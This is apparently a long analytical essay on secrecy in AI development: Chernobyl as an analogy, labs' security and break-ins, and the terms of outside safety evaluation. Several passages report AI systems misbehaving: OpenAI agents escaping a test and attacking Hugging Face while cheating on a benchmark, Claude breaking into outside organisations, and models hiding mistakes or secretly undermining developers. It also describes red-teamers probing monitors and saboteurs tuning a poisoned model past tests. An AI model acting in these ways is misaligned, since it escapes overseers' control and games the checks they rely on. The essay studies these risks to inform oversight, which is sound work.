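The operators at Chernobyl also did not learn the full reason for the 15-rod limit. The operating procedures treated it as a way to keep power evenly spread through the core, but it also determined whether the emergency shutdown would work. Each rod had a graphite section below the part that absorbed neutrons. When a fully raised rod began to descend, the graphite pushed water out of the bottom of the core, which briefly sped up the reaction there. The other rods could suppress this effect if only a few were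 fully raised, but if nearly all of them were, pressing the emergency button could make the reactor surge.

Engineers at the Ignalina station in Lithuania discovered the effect in 1983. The chief design organisation wrote to every station with such reactors that it intended to limit how many rods operators could withdraw completely, but it never did, and the matter was apparently forgotten. The warning went to the right places, but nobody was responsible for making sure they acted on it, so secrecy does not explain this failure.

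On 26 April 1986 the operators at Chernobyl ran a test with far too few control rods in the core. When one of them pressed the emergency button, the descending rods probably triggered the explosion of a reactor that was already unstable. A Soviet commission, whose 1991 report the IAEA reprinted, thought that the staff might not have taken this risk if the designers had told them why a minimum number of rods was required. Feynman had refused to give the workers at Oak Ridge safety rules without this kind of explanation.

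Soviet secrecy then misled the outside investigators. At a meeting in Vienna in August 1986, Soviet experts blamed the Chernobyl accident almost entirely on the operators and did not reveal the fault in the control rods. Reports to the Soviet government had identified defects in the reactor's design by early June. The IAEA's advisers found the Soviet explanation plausible and repeated much of it. They did not put more weight on the design until 1992, when they acknowledged that their first report would have been different if they had known about the rods.

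Secrecy was only one cause of the Chernobyl disaster, and Yusov and colleagues call it an indirect factor. The IAEA blames poor communication between organisations, inadequate safety analysis and pressure to produce electricity, though it still criticises the operators for changing the test on the spot. The regulator was also weak, and until 1984 it was part of the weapons ministry, whose designs it had to judge. *Reasons and scale of the accident*, published by the Chernobyl plant, says that people knew about the reactor's shortcomings long before 1986 and that there were plans to upgrade it.

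Openness alone would not have been enough. The IAEA says the Soviet Union also failed to act on the publicly available lessons of the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in the United States.

### Does the comparison hold for AI?

AI developers already use compartmentalisation, so they can repeat the mistake made at Oak Ridge. Whoever decides who needs to know about a danger may not understand it well enough to judge. The engineer who handles a dataset and the tester who finds strange behaviour in a model may each have only part of the explanation. The risk is greatest with a new technology, because nobody yet knows all its dangers.

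The flaw behind the Leningrad accident was common to all RBMK reactors, much as poisoned public data can affect several AI developers' models. The two Soviet ministries answered to one government, which could have ordered them to share what they knew. Private ownership makes the problem worse in AI because competing companies have no such common superior, and they may fear that an honest account of a failure will help a rival or frighten customers.

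Lessons from accidents may spread more easily between AI companies than they did in secret nuclear programmes. AI companies cannot threaten their staff with prison for naming the material they work on, although governments can prosecute people who steal trade secrets. Their engineers also change jobs and take their experience of past failures with them. An engineer in Borets's position might hear about an accident from a colleague who used to work at the company where it happened. The same movement of staff also spreads the methods that a developer wants to keep secret.

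Software is also much harder to track than uranium. An inspector who weighs a stock of uranium and later finds the same amount can be fairly sure that none is missing. But a developer would still have its model weights even if a thief or a secret project had copied them, so inspectors would instead have to watch the computers that train and run the models.

Copying can also limit the damage from an attack. A developer that loses a data centre may still have its weights and code elsewhere, whereas Iraq had no copy of the Osirak reactor to restore. The developer could therefore resume work sooner than Iraq did and would have less need to find a new technical route.

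An AI project would be harder to hide after a bombing than a nuclear programme, though. Iran can keep a few hundred kilograms of uranium in a tunnel, but a large data centre is far more conspicuous. A threatened developer or its government is therefore more likely to do what Iraq did at Tuwaitha and hide the purpose of work at a known site. Running a finished model would be easier to hide than training a new one because it takes much less hardware.

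Iran's response to inspectors would carry over most directly to an AI project under state control. A government that expects an attack will suspect any inspector who counts its chips or maps its buildings, even one who means no harm. A private company under no such threat has less reason to react this way, but its government might decide how it treats inspectors.

These cases are also a very small sample, and writers have chosen them partly because they ended badly or nearly did. Secret work that goes well attracts less attention. The Soviet commission quotes officials who said that military reactors had run for many years without accidents, and that this record had persuaded the industry that good operating instructions were enough to guarantee safety.

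The evidence about attacks is just as thin. Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* surveys the cases in which countries bombed nuclear facilities or considered doing so, and finds such attacks relatively rare. Syria seems to have responded differently from Iraq, since there is no public evidence that it rebuilt the reactor Israel bombed in 2007. To find out how often attacks drive programmes underground, researchers would have to compare attacked programmes with similar ones that were not attacked, some of which went underground anyway, as Iran's did at Fordow. Even for nuclear programmes, there are too few cases, and the countries differ too much, to give a reliable rate.

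## What have AI developers concealed and hardened so far?

By late 2026, the leading American AI developers had restricted access to parts of their code and offices, hired staff from intelligence agencies and moved engineers into security work. The industry as a whole had become less open about how it builds its models. Developers mainly cite theft and spying when they explain their security measures.

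### A scale for security

The usual scale for rating a developer's security comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, which RAND published in 2024 after interviewing 32 experts, 14 of them staff at frontier AI companies. The scale has five levels, each describing which attackers a developer could probably stop from stealing its model weights.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
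| 2 | Skilled professionals who make a moderate effort or attack whatever is easiest |
| 3 | Criminal gangs and insiders |
| 4 | The most capable states' hackers in their routine operations |
| 5 | The same hackers when the target is a top priority |

The scale covers only the theft and copying of weights. RAND deliberately left out the integrity and availability of models, so even a level 5 rating is weak evidence of protection from sabotage.

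Protection against theft can make sabotage easier. RAND urges developers to move all copies of their weights onto a few closely monitored systems, which gives thieves fewer places to look but also leaves fewer copies for a saboteur to destroy.

It also recommends a physical limit on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. This works because frontier models are so large. At one megabyte per second, a thief would need about 23 days to copy a two-terabyte model, and security staff might notice in that time. Anthropic announced a limit of this kind in May 2025. Such a limit does much less to protect a developer's methods, which staff can memorize.

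Developers have good reason not to publish detailed ratings of their own security, but their general statements suggest that none has reached the top of the scale. In 2024 RAND thought that it was not yet possible to protect a model connected to the internet from the most capable attackers, and that the necessary measures might take five years to develop. When Anthropic strengthened its security in May 2025, it said that the new standard did not cover sophisticated insiders or state programmes aimed specifically at the company. This standard is roughly level 3, without full protection from insiders.

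Hayes reports in *Nvidia's Spy Scandal Exposes Leaks in America's Prized AI Secrets* that Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who recently joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit parent, said at a lecture in Toronto in November 2026 that "we are not able to adequately secure AI developments". Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the interviewer Luisa Rodriguez that security experts at major AI companies assume China has probably penetrated them already. Kokotajlo's account is second-hand and the experts were guessing, but it suggests that they do not believe their companies have reached level 4.

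### What break-ins revealed

In July 2026, three researchers from Hacktron, a small security firm in India, broke into OpenAI using a model from its rival Anthropic, according to CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model*. Infobae's *Hackearon a Anthropic en 12 horas* (2026) reports that they started with a malicious image on OpenAI's public developer forum and reached its internal code in less than 72 hours. They spent less than $3,000 on AI, and OpenAI paid them $6,500 for reporting the flaws.

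Level 2 should usually stop an attack of this size. But the scale rates the protection of model weights, and the researchers got into staff accounts and shared code. OpenAI says it does not keep weights in that code store. The break-in is therefore better evidence of the company's general security than of how easily somebody could steal a model.

In October a start-up called Cathedral broke into Anthropic. Its human researchers had tried for several days and failed, but its AI agents got in within 12 hours through flaws in other companies' business software, according to TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours*. The agents reached meeting transcripts, salary information and staff messages on Slack. Anthropic said that they did not reach its source code or weights and that it cut off their access the same day.

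Both companies had an interest in how the story was received. Cathedral sells cybersecurity to the US government, and Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public. Anthropic said Cathedral had exaggerated the risk to national security and had not disclosed everything it did. Alex Stamos, an outside security expert who reviewed the findings for The Washington Post, thought Cathedral had found something important and Anthropic could have done much better.

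Infobae suggests thinking of each AI developer as two companies. One builds the model behind strong defences, while the other pays salaries and sells licences using ordinary business software. But the second company also holds many of the first one's secrets. A former OpenAI researcher pointed out that Slack conversations can reveal how a company trains its models even if an intruder never accesses the weights, according to Lebanon24's summary of a November 2026 Vox report.

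Several news sites rewrote that Vox report, and many readers probably learned of the break-ins this way. Vox had taken its accounts of the break-ins from earlier sources. The Washington Post had already reported Cathedral's break-in, using the start-up's own account, and CBS News had covered Hacktron's. The later articles therefore don't independently confirm the break-ins. Vox added interviews about why security was weak, including one with David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team until September 2026.

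### The recorder behind the television

The recording-device case at OpenAI involves an alleged insider. According to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), on about 30 September 2026 staff found an audio recorder wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room. OpenAI concluded that somebody had installed it two days earlier. The recordings were encrypted.

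Prosecutors accuse an engineer who had worked at OpenAI since July 2025. Security cameras filmed him near the room on several days, although he had no authority to enter it or attend meetings there. He also used a workplace software tool to ask about meeting rooms, their calendars and where the company's leaders worked, according to Hindustan Times' *Saudi OpenAI engineer arrested over hidden recording device* (2026). In the same week, somebody used a chatbot account associated with his wife to ask how to build a continuous recorder and encrypt its memory card.

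On 5 October he allegedly went into the room and seemed to look behind the television. That day security staff opened a bag left in another room and found his wallet, his identity card and a second, similar recorder, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Employee Charged Over Hidden Recording Device* (2026). Federal agents arrested him four days later. His lawyers have asked the public to withhold judgment, and no court has decided whether the allegations are true.

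The engineer's motive is unclear. Officials say he wanted to capture conversations about OpenAI's technology, according to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026). According to a court filing reported by Reuters in The Indian Express, he was in regular contact with a member of the Saudi royal family who wanted to recruit him for a new AI venture. He had also looked for internal documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia. He might have wanted to help a foreign government, a future employer or himself. Prosecutors have charged him only with intercepting conversations or trying to intercept them.

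If the allegations are true, OpenAI's rules had kept the engineer out of the meetings, so he needed a recorder. But an ordinary workplace tool may have helped him choose where to put it.

### Years of warnings, then a rush to improve

Several former OpenAI employees told Reuters that the discovery did not surprise them. According to the Reuters report in The Indian Express, some staff had complained about security to the company's leaders and board since before ChatGPT launched in late 2022. Some concluded that management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic than about security.

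One of their main complaints was about a single large repository that held most of the company's code. Anyone with access could see the details of many projects unrelated to their own work. Its size and confusing structure may once have deterred intruders, but AI agents can now search it quickly. Staff also worried about research notes on Slack and GitHub, a service for storing code. OpenAI replied that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict controls.

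In 2023 an outsider broke into OpenAI and took details about its GPT-4 model. The company said the intruder had reached only Slack channels open to all its staff. It did not announce the break-in, because the intruder had taken no customer data, according to The Blaze's *Hacker stole OpenAI secrets in 2023*. After the break-in, Leopold Aschenbrenner, then a researcher at the company, showed some board members an internal memo he had written, titled "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab".

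OpenAI has since restricted access to sensitive work and begun regular security reviews of its internal tools, including the sandboxes meant to isolate new models while researchers test them. In August 2026 Thibault Sottiaux, a senior executive, moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to security work, according to one of Reuters' sources. The company is planning another internal security drive.

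The August move came before anyone found the recorder, so that discovery cannot have prompted it. The move came soon after two incidents in July: Hacktron's break-in, and a test in which OpenAI's own agents escaped and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI had to guard against both intruders and escapes by its own models.

### Former spies and locked buildings

Developers have also hired former intelligence and counterintelligence staff. According to a Financial Times investigation summarised in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI has recruited from the CIA. In August 2025 it hired Aristedes Mahairas, who had spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, to run its corporate security. Paul Nakasone, a former head of the National Security Agency, sits on its board. OpenAI has also put turnstiles in its offices and closed off some areas.

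Anthropic has hired former intelligence staff to watch for risks among its own employees. Its national security advisory council includes David Cohen, who was twice deputy director of the CIA. At Meta, the team working on superintelligence has a building that other employees cannot enter, and even senior vice-presidents need permission to visit.

These measures make it harder for a spy to move around a company. They also let fewer honest employees see what the most important team is doing, which was part of the problem at Oak Ridge.

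The new security is still uneven. In *AI #192*, Zvi Mowshowitz complains that both OpenAI and Anthropic do much of their work through Slack because nobody has had time to find something better. A more restrictive system would also limit the kind of open discussion found in academic research, which both companies have tried to keep, partly because it attracts good staff and leads to new ideas.

### Less openness to the public

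The Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by researchers at Stanford and other universities, measures what developers tell the public. A company gets one point for each of the 100 indicators it satisfies. The indicators cover the data, labour and computing behind a model, its abilities and risks, and how people use it after release.

The average score rose from 37 in October 2023 to 58 in May 2024, then fell to 40 in December 2025. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney each scored 14. Companies revealed least about their training data, the computing power they used and the effects of their models after release.

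Part of this change comes from changes in the method. In 2023 the researchers looked for public information themselves. In 2024 they asked companies to submit reports, which led some to publish details for the first time. For the 2025 edition they revised the indicators and added companies such as DeepSeek and xAI. The 18-point fall is therefore good evidence that the industry was not very open in 2025, but weaker evidence that each company had become more secretive.

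The index also cannot show whether a company tells regulators or outside evaluators more than it tells the public. A developer could score badly while giving evaluators everything they need, or publish a lot about its data but refuse to let anyone test its most dangerous model.

### Competing reasons for secrecy

Theft is the best-documented reason for tighter security. In January 2026 a jury convicted a former Google engineer accused of stealing AI secrets for China. According to Constantin, Anthropic reported in its stock-market filing that people using false identities have applied for jobs there, and warned that foreign states or competitors might pressure employees. Restricting access to model weights, vetting staff and locking buildings all make sense against such threats.

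A rival can also learn from a model without stealing its weights. In distillation, a developer trains a new model on the answers of a more capable one. Wright (2026) writes in *The Nvidia Scandal Is Only Half the Story of China’s AI Workarounds* that Chinese developers are finding increasingly creative ways to do this with American models, and notes that the practice is not technically illegal in the United States. Securing the weights does not prevent distillation, so a developer worried about it has a reason to show customers less of how its models reach their answers.

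Competition explains more of what developers have stopped publishing than the threat of sabotage does. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it left the model's size, hardware, training method and data out of the technical report, citing competition and safety. These details could save a competitor time and money even if it had no wish to harm OpenAI.

Competition can also make security worse. Will DePue, a researcher who resigned from OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security", according to The Indian Express. According to Nelson's *Nvidia's Spy Scandal Shows How Easily America's AI Secrets Could Slip Out*, Robinson told Vox that market pressure made it hard to be careful enough, and that security sometimes had less prestige than alignment research, which is work on making AI systems do what people intend.

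By 2023, OpenAI had stopped publishing the main facts about its best model, but many of its staff could still read the code for projects they did not work on. If state attackers had been its main worry, it would probably have tightened internal access much earlier. It seems more likely that OpenAI wanted to withhold its methods from competitors without slowing down its own engineers.

Litigation gives developers another reason to say little about training data. Copyright owners are suing several of them, and a published list of sources could become evidence in court. Companies would seldom admit to this motive, but it fits the index's finding that training data is one of the subjects they disclose least about. IBM's score suggests that developers can disclose much more, but IBM sells mainly to businesses, which may want assurances about where a model's data came from.

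A company preparing to offer shares to the public has reason to avoid bad publicity about its security, and Reuters notes that delays from extra security could complicate the plans of OpenAI and Anthropic. But the company also has to tell investors about serious risks, and Anthropic described the fake job applicants in a filing that did so.

Developers also have a newer reason to harden their systems, which is that the models themselves can be dangerous. Gallagher, Manson and Robertson report in *Anthropic, OpenAI cyber failures raise concerns over US national security* that Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 that Claude had broken into outside organisations during tests that should have had no internet access. They also report that cybersecurity experts faulted the safeguards at both Anthropic and OpenAI. A better sandbox protects the public from the model without requiring the developer to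 hide anything from evaluators, though it may change how evaluators access the model.

Hayes, whose article discloses the use of AI tools, reports that Anthropic cited concerns about China when it heavily redacted an independent report on its AI progress. If that is accurate, concerns about a rival state are already limiting what the public can read. Those concerns could be about theft, competition or attack, and each would justify removing different passages.

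### How much is fear of sabotage?

The measures reported so far mostly limit who can read sensitive material, enter facilities or overhear conversations. A developer that mainly feared sabotage would have somewhat different priorities from one that mainly feared theft. It would want backups that an intruder could not alter, and close checks on who can change training code and data. It might also hide which site was running its most important training, and it would be wary of keeping every copy of the weights in a few places.

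Developers use several data centres, but this is weak evidence of deliberate dispersal. The need for power and computing capacity is enough to explain why they build at multiple sites. The Indiana site that serves Anthropic, for example, already draws so much power that few places could quickly supply several times as much. Many of the sites are also publicly known, which would be strange if developers were trying to hide them from missiles.

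Precautions against theft can also protect against sabotage. An engineer who cannot open a project's code cannot copy or corrupt it, and staff vetting may catch saboteurs as well as spies. When OpenAI writes about foreign governments, it does not always specify what it expects them to do. Developers might also take precautions against sabotage without announcing them, so a lack of public evidence does not prove that there are none.

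Fear of sabotage probably accounts for very little of today's secrecy. Developers most likely leave details out of their publications because of competition and, to a lesser extent, litigation. Theft and spying explain most of the new locks, vetting and restrictions on staff, and the sandbox failures of July 2026 explain part of the recent rush to improve internal security. If developers come to fear sabotage as well, they will add precautions against it to restrictions that already exist for other reasons. Those existing restrictions would probably remain even if rival states agreed never to attack.

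## How does secrecy affect safety evaluation?

Safety evaluators try to establish what a model can do, how it behaves and whether its safeguards work. Outside evaluators who cannot see the training data face the same difficulty whether the developer is hiding it from competitors, thieves or saboteurs. The harm from withholding information depends on which conclusions evaluators need it for, and sharing it is riskier the more damage an attacker could do with it.

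### What evaluators need, and what attackers could do with it

Evaluators usually test a model by sending it tasks over the internet, without holding its weights. Access to the public version may not be enough. If that version refuses to help with a cyberattack, the evaluator cannot tell whether the model lacks the skill or its safeguards stopped it. When METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol before release, OpenAI supplied the final model and a "railfree" version, which presumably lacked the usual safeguards. METR could also read the raw chain of thought, the text in which the model works through a problem before it answers (METR, 2026). Without that text, an evaluator has less evidence that a well-behaved model is not planning something it leaves out of its answers.

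A criminal with the same login could use the unguarded version for hacking, and a competitor could train its own model on the chain of thought. A saboteur would gain less, because sending tasks to a model does not change it.

The tested version of a model also has to resemble the one in use. Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, thinks developers' published evaluations may not represent how they run models internally, sometimes with safeguards switched off (Gioino, 2026, *'We can't trust them completely'*).

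Evaluators also need time. If an evaluator has a 10 per cent chance of finding a particular fault each week, the chance of missing it is 81 per cent after two weeks and 28 per cent after twelve. A clean result from the two-week test is therefore weak evidence of safety. Preparation takes some of that time. Many earlier evaluations treated models like chatbots, according to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), but newer models can carry out long tasks with software tools, and an evaluator who sets up the tools badly will underestimate the models. A longer test gives an attacker more time to exploit the evaluator's login, though the developer may worry more about delaying the release.

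Details of a model's training help explain a good test result. The model may have passed because it saw the questions during training. Or it may have learned to hide its mistakes, in which case its good behaviour could disappear outside the test. An evaluator who cannot examine the training cannot rule out these explanations. But the same details would help a competitor and show a saboteur which data sources to poison and which filters to evade.

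The developer's own test results can change a conclusion about how fast AI is improving. On 5 November 2026 METR published a study of the pace of progress at Anthropic. Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could see one jump, at the Mythos model, and otherwise no change in the rate of progress. When METR included unreleased models, it estimated that Anthropic's benchmark scores had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. A thief could also use such results to choose which unreleased model to steal. Records of what the company's monitoring had missed would be more useful to a saboteur.

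A developer can restrict an investigation by limiting its subject. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, agreed with OpenAI to study only the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration in the attack. This excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and its planned repairs. The investigators could explain much of what the agents had done but could not judge whether OpenAI had fixed the problem.

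Finally, evaluators need freedom to publish. If a developer can block a report, the absence of bad news tells the public very little. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what METR published about GPT-5.6 Sol. Companies did not have to approve the whole of METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), an earlier pilot project, but until they approved the use of their private information, they could withdraw without any announcement. A reader could not know whether a company with worse results had dropped out. Publishing methods or unfixed flaws can help attackers, but an evaluator can often leave those out and still report the main finding and what it could not check.

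### Would a small group miss too much?

The AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025), by Daniel Kokotajlo, argues against leaving safety judgements to insiders. Kokotajlo thinks there is a good chance that somebody will train AGI before 2030, and he expects the developer to keep it secret at first while using it to speed up further research. Only a small group could then look for faults, and a few leaders would decide which warnings to take seriously.

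Kokotajlo thinks secrecy would make it more likely that people lose control of the system. Nobody has a proven method for making AGI safe, so it is hard to know in advance whose expertise will matter. A wider scientific community might include several people who would recognise a fault that everyone in a small cleared group would miss. Kokotajlo also objects that secrecy would concentrate power among those who controlled the system.

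METR lists two recent exercises that support the claim that newcomers notice what insiders miss. In March 2026 one of its employees spent three weeks attacking parts of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. In October an employee each from METR and Redwood Research did a similar exercise at OpenAI and also made new discoveries. But these people worked by arrangement with the companies, so their success is better evidence for admitting a few skilled outsiders than for telling everyone. Emilio Segrè's visit to Oak Ridge, where he noticed the dangerous tank of uranium solution, supports the same conclusion.

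Kokotajlo expects rivals to race about as hard as they can whether or not they know how far a project has come, though he once shared the obvious objection that knowing would make them race harder. He also expects the Chinese government to find out even if the American public does not, and compares this with the atomic bomb project, which stayed secret from Congress but not from the Soviet Union. This is a good answer for a rival state with skilled spies, but a weaker one for another American company, which may have no comparable way to learn the secret.

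### Leaks, tampering and gamed tests

Every organisation that receives sensitive information is also a possible target. In March 2026, for example, attackers stole a key that let them run publicly available models on METR's account. Over three weeks they used credits worth about $600,000, which the models' developer had given METR. The spending went unnoticed partly because METR's staff were used to running very large tests.

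In May a different campaign used AI agents to search METR's systems for weaknesses. METR thought the attackers wanted money and possibly access to frontier models. During the same period METR accidentally exposed a database that included some output from private models. An independent researcher found and reported the flaw, and METR (2026) found no sign that the attackers had exploited it. METR keeps information about training methods, release dates and internal incidents behind stricter barriers, but developers that share such information still have to trust METR's security as well as their own.

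Giving evaluators wider access need not increase the risk of tampering as much as the risk of leaks. An evaluator may need to read training code but seldom needs permission to change it. If a test requires further training, the developer can provide a separate copy of the model. These precautions protect the original model from a corrupt evaluator, but not from a thief who uses what the evaluator learned to plan an attack. Outside tests can also go wrong without a human attacker. OpenAI (2026) reported that models had gone beyond the intended boundaries of tests at two outside partners.

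Developers can also train models to do well on published test questions, and may do so by accident if they collect the questions along with other public text. A saboteur can keep adjusting a corrupted model until a public test no longer detects the corruption. Models may cheat too. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity benchmark, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* in Tom's Guide. Evaluators can reduce the problem by publishing their method but not the questions, although other researchers then cannot repeat exactly the same test.

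### Three reviewers or ten?

Adding reviewers makes it more likely that someone finds a fault, but also that someone leaks something harmful. Suppose each reviewer independently has a 30 per cent chance of finding a serious fault in a model and a 1 per cent chance of causing a harmful leak. Going from three reviewers to ten lowers the chance that they all miss the fault from about 34 per cent (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7) to about 3 per cent. It also raises the chance of at least one leak from about 3 per cent to about 10 per cent.

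The seven extra reviewers lower the chance of missing the fault by 31 percentage points and raise the chance of a leak by nearly 7. They are therefore worth having unless a leak would be almost five times as harmful as missing the fault.

This assumes that the fault exists, but reviewers can leak even when there is no fault. If only one model in ten has such a fault, the extra reviewers prevent a miss in about 3 per cent of cases but add nearly 7 percentage points to the chance of a leak. They are then worth adding only if a missed fault would do more than twice as much harm as a leak. Each additional reviewer also helps less than the one before. When the fault exists, the fourth reviewer reduces the chance of missing it by about 10 points, but the tenth reduces it by only about 1.

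Shared blind spots reduce the benefit of adding reviewers much further. Suppose half of serious faults are invisible to all these reviewers because they use the same methods, and each reviewer has a 0.6 chance of finding any other fault. Each still finds 30 per cent of faults on average, but three reviewers now miss 53 per cent and ten miss 50 per cent. Adding seven reviewers reduces the share of missed faults by only 3 percentage points, and increases the risk of leaks as much as before.

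Adding one person with different methods to the original three would help more. If that person has an independent 0.3 chance of finding either kind of fault, the chance of a miss falls from 53 to 37 per cent, while the chance of a leak rises only from 3 to 4 per cent. Kokotajlo's argument is therefore strongest as a case for adding people with different methods. A large group with similar backgrounds and the same training may find few more faults than a small one.

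Secrecy can give every evaluator the same blind spot. If none of them may see the model's architecture, the design of its neural network, they can all miss a fault that the design would have revealed. A company can instead give an AI reviewer access to confidential material. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes how Anthropic gave its model Mythos 5 access to internal documents, code and Slack channels, and had it review a company risk report. Mythos 5 could read far more than most outsiders, but it may share some weaknesses with the related models whose risks it was judging.

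### Reading what the public cannot

In an unredacted review, an outsider reads the full version of a report that the developer has redacted for the public. In October 2025, METR reviewed a pilot report by Anthropic on "sabotage risk", which here means the risk that a model itself would secretly undermine the people using it. Anthropic gave METR the full report, an unredacted draft of an internal review, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees (METR, 2025). METR agreed with Anthropic's assessment of the risk.

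In a similar 2026 review of Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions about specific parts of its report. METR (2026) also judged the redactions, including how much Anthropic had removed and whether its public reasons for the cuts were convincing. For a separate review of Anthropic's claims about automated research, METR saw five passages that Anthropic had cut from the public version (METR, *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, 2026).

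These arrangements help a reader who suspects that a developer has redacted evidence against its own conclusion. The reader still cannot see the redacted passage, but learns that somebody outside the company has read it. Reviewers can also criticize what they read. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, one METR review questioned a risk report's methodology but affirmed that the risk was low. Reviewing an unredacted report is less useful for finding evidence that the developer never included, because the reviewer starts from the developer's argument.

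METR's November 2026 study of progress at Anthropic went further, because METR carried out its own analysis. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR worked with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. Mowshowitz quotes METR as saying that the information it could use included scores for unreleased models, measures of computing power and about 15 staff interviews. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld relevant information that it considered too sensitive.

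METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. It attributed most of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to redact anything in it and removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could still tell readers which findings depended on the missing evidence, but it accepted that the public would have to trust its judgement more than was ideal.

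Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He defended them in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying the details were commercially sensitive and might give others "a roadmap" for going faster. This is a serious reason to hide methods, even for someone who wants AI development to slow down. But the redactions do little to reduce a foreign rival's fear of the project, because the public version still reported that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed and that METR had found no clear obstacle to further progress in the next year.

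### Testing by government institutes

Government institutes can also test a model without its developer showing it to everyone. In June 2024 the UK AI Security Institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release and shared the results with its American counterpart. Two months later OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the American institute access to major new models before and after release, according to FedScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute*.

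OpenAI said in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025) that it had worked with government institutes and private evaluators, and had given outside assessors early versions of its o3 model as well as the final release candidates. Earlier versions help evaluators see when a behaviour appeared and give them more time before the company decides on a release.

A government can vet its testers and may let them use classified weapons knowledge that private evaluators lack. But the public may not see the results. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it reports outside findings in its own documents about each model "where possible and relevant", so the developer decides much of what those documents tell readers about the tests. Government testing may also do little to reassure a foreign rival, which will see the testers as part of the state it fears.

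### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, and Anthropic committed to admitting them. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged on 12 September to do the same. Embedded evaluators have continuing access to a developer's models and staff, so they can follow a problem during training instead of receiving a finished model shortly before its release.

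Agreeing on terms took longer. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported that both companies had sought significant control over publication because they feared leaks of trade secrets. On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of its own risk-assessment teams. They could not see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with METR much as they would with colleagues who study the same risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

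Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings. It can require redactions in narrowly defined categories, and METR can publicly dispute a redaction without revealing what it covers. METR had weaker rights in the November study, which McCandlish said was separate from the embedded programme, so the heavy redactions in that study do not show that these newer terms have failed.

On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The table compares several arrangements at the two companies.

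| Evaluator and developer | What it examines | What it may publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Its findings without approval, subject to narrow redactions |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August risk report | Only what Anthropic approves |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI without its safeguards noticing | Two reports, from which OpenAI may redact confidential information |
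| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | No results about models used only inside the company |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models during training | Lessons from the work, though its assessments are mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

The OpenAI projects could still produce important evidence. Apollo will send a team of six for four months to test four claims, including that training did not reward models for subverting their developers. The team will see selected training data, earlier versions of models and records from OpenAI's monitoring systems. OpenAI cannot demand a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour.

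Mowshowitz argues in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the agreements fall short of employee-level access. They are short pilots, the evaluators cannot use Slack, and OpenAI limits whom they can talk to. In his view, none of the pilots checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. OpenAI says METR's task is narrower than METR had proposed. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless it can establish the finding independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. This rule protects readers from mistaken rumours, but it makes an employee's warning harder to use when the records do not support it. Apollo can at least report that OpenAI refused to confirm something.

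Mikita Balesni, one of the three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed, watched outside auditors bargain for slightly better access during his last week at the company. He wondered why they had to bargain, since Altman had already promised employee-like access. Balesni is in dispute with the company, but the published terms support his complaint.

The companies also choose their evaluators. Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay for its work directly, although the two already run a business group together. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the developers they assess. METR depends less on such business, but it still needs developers to give it access. It also sometimes uses computing time that they provide for free, as the stolen credits showed.

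### What access cannot repair

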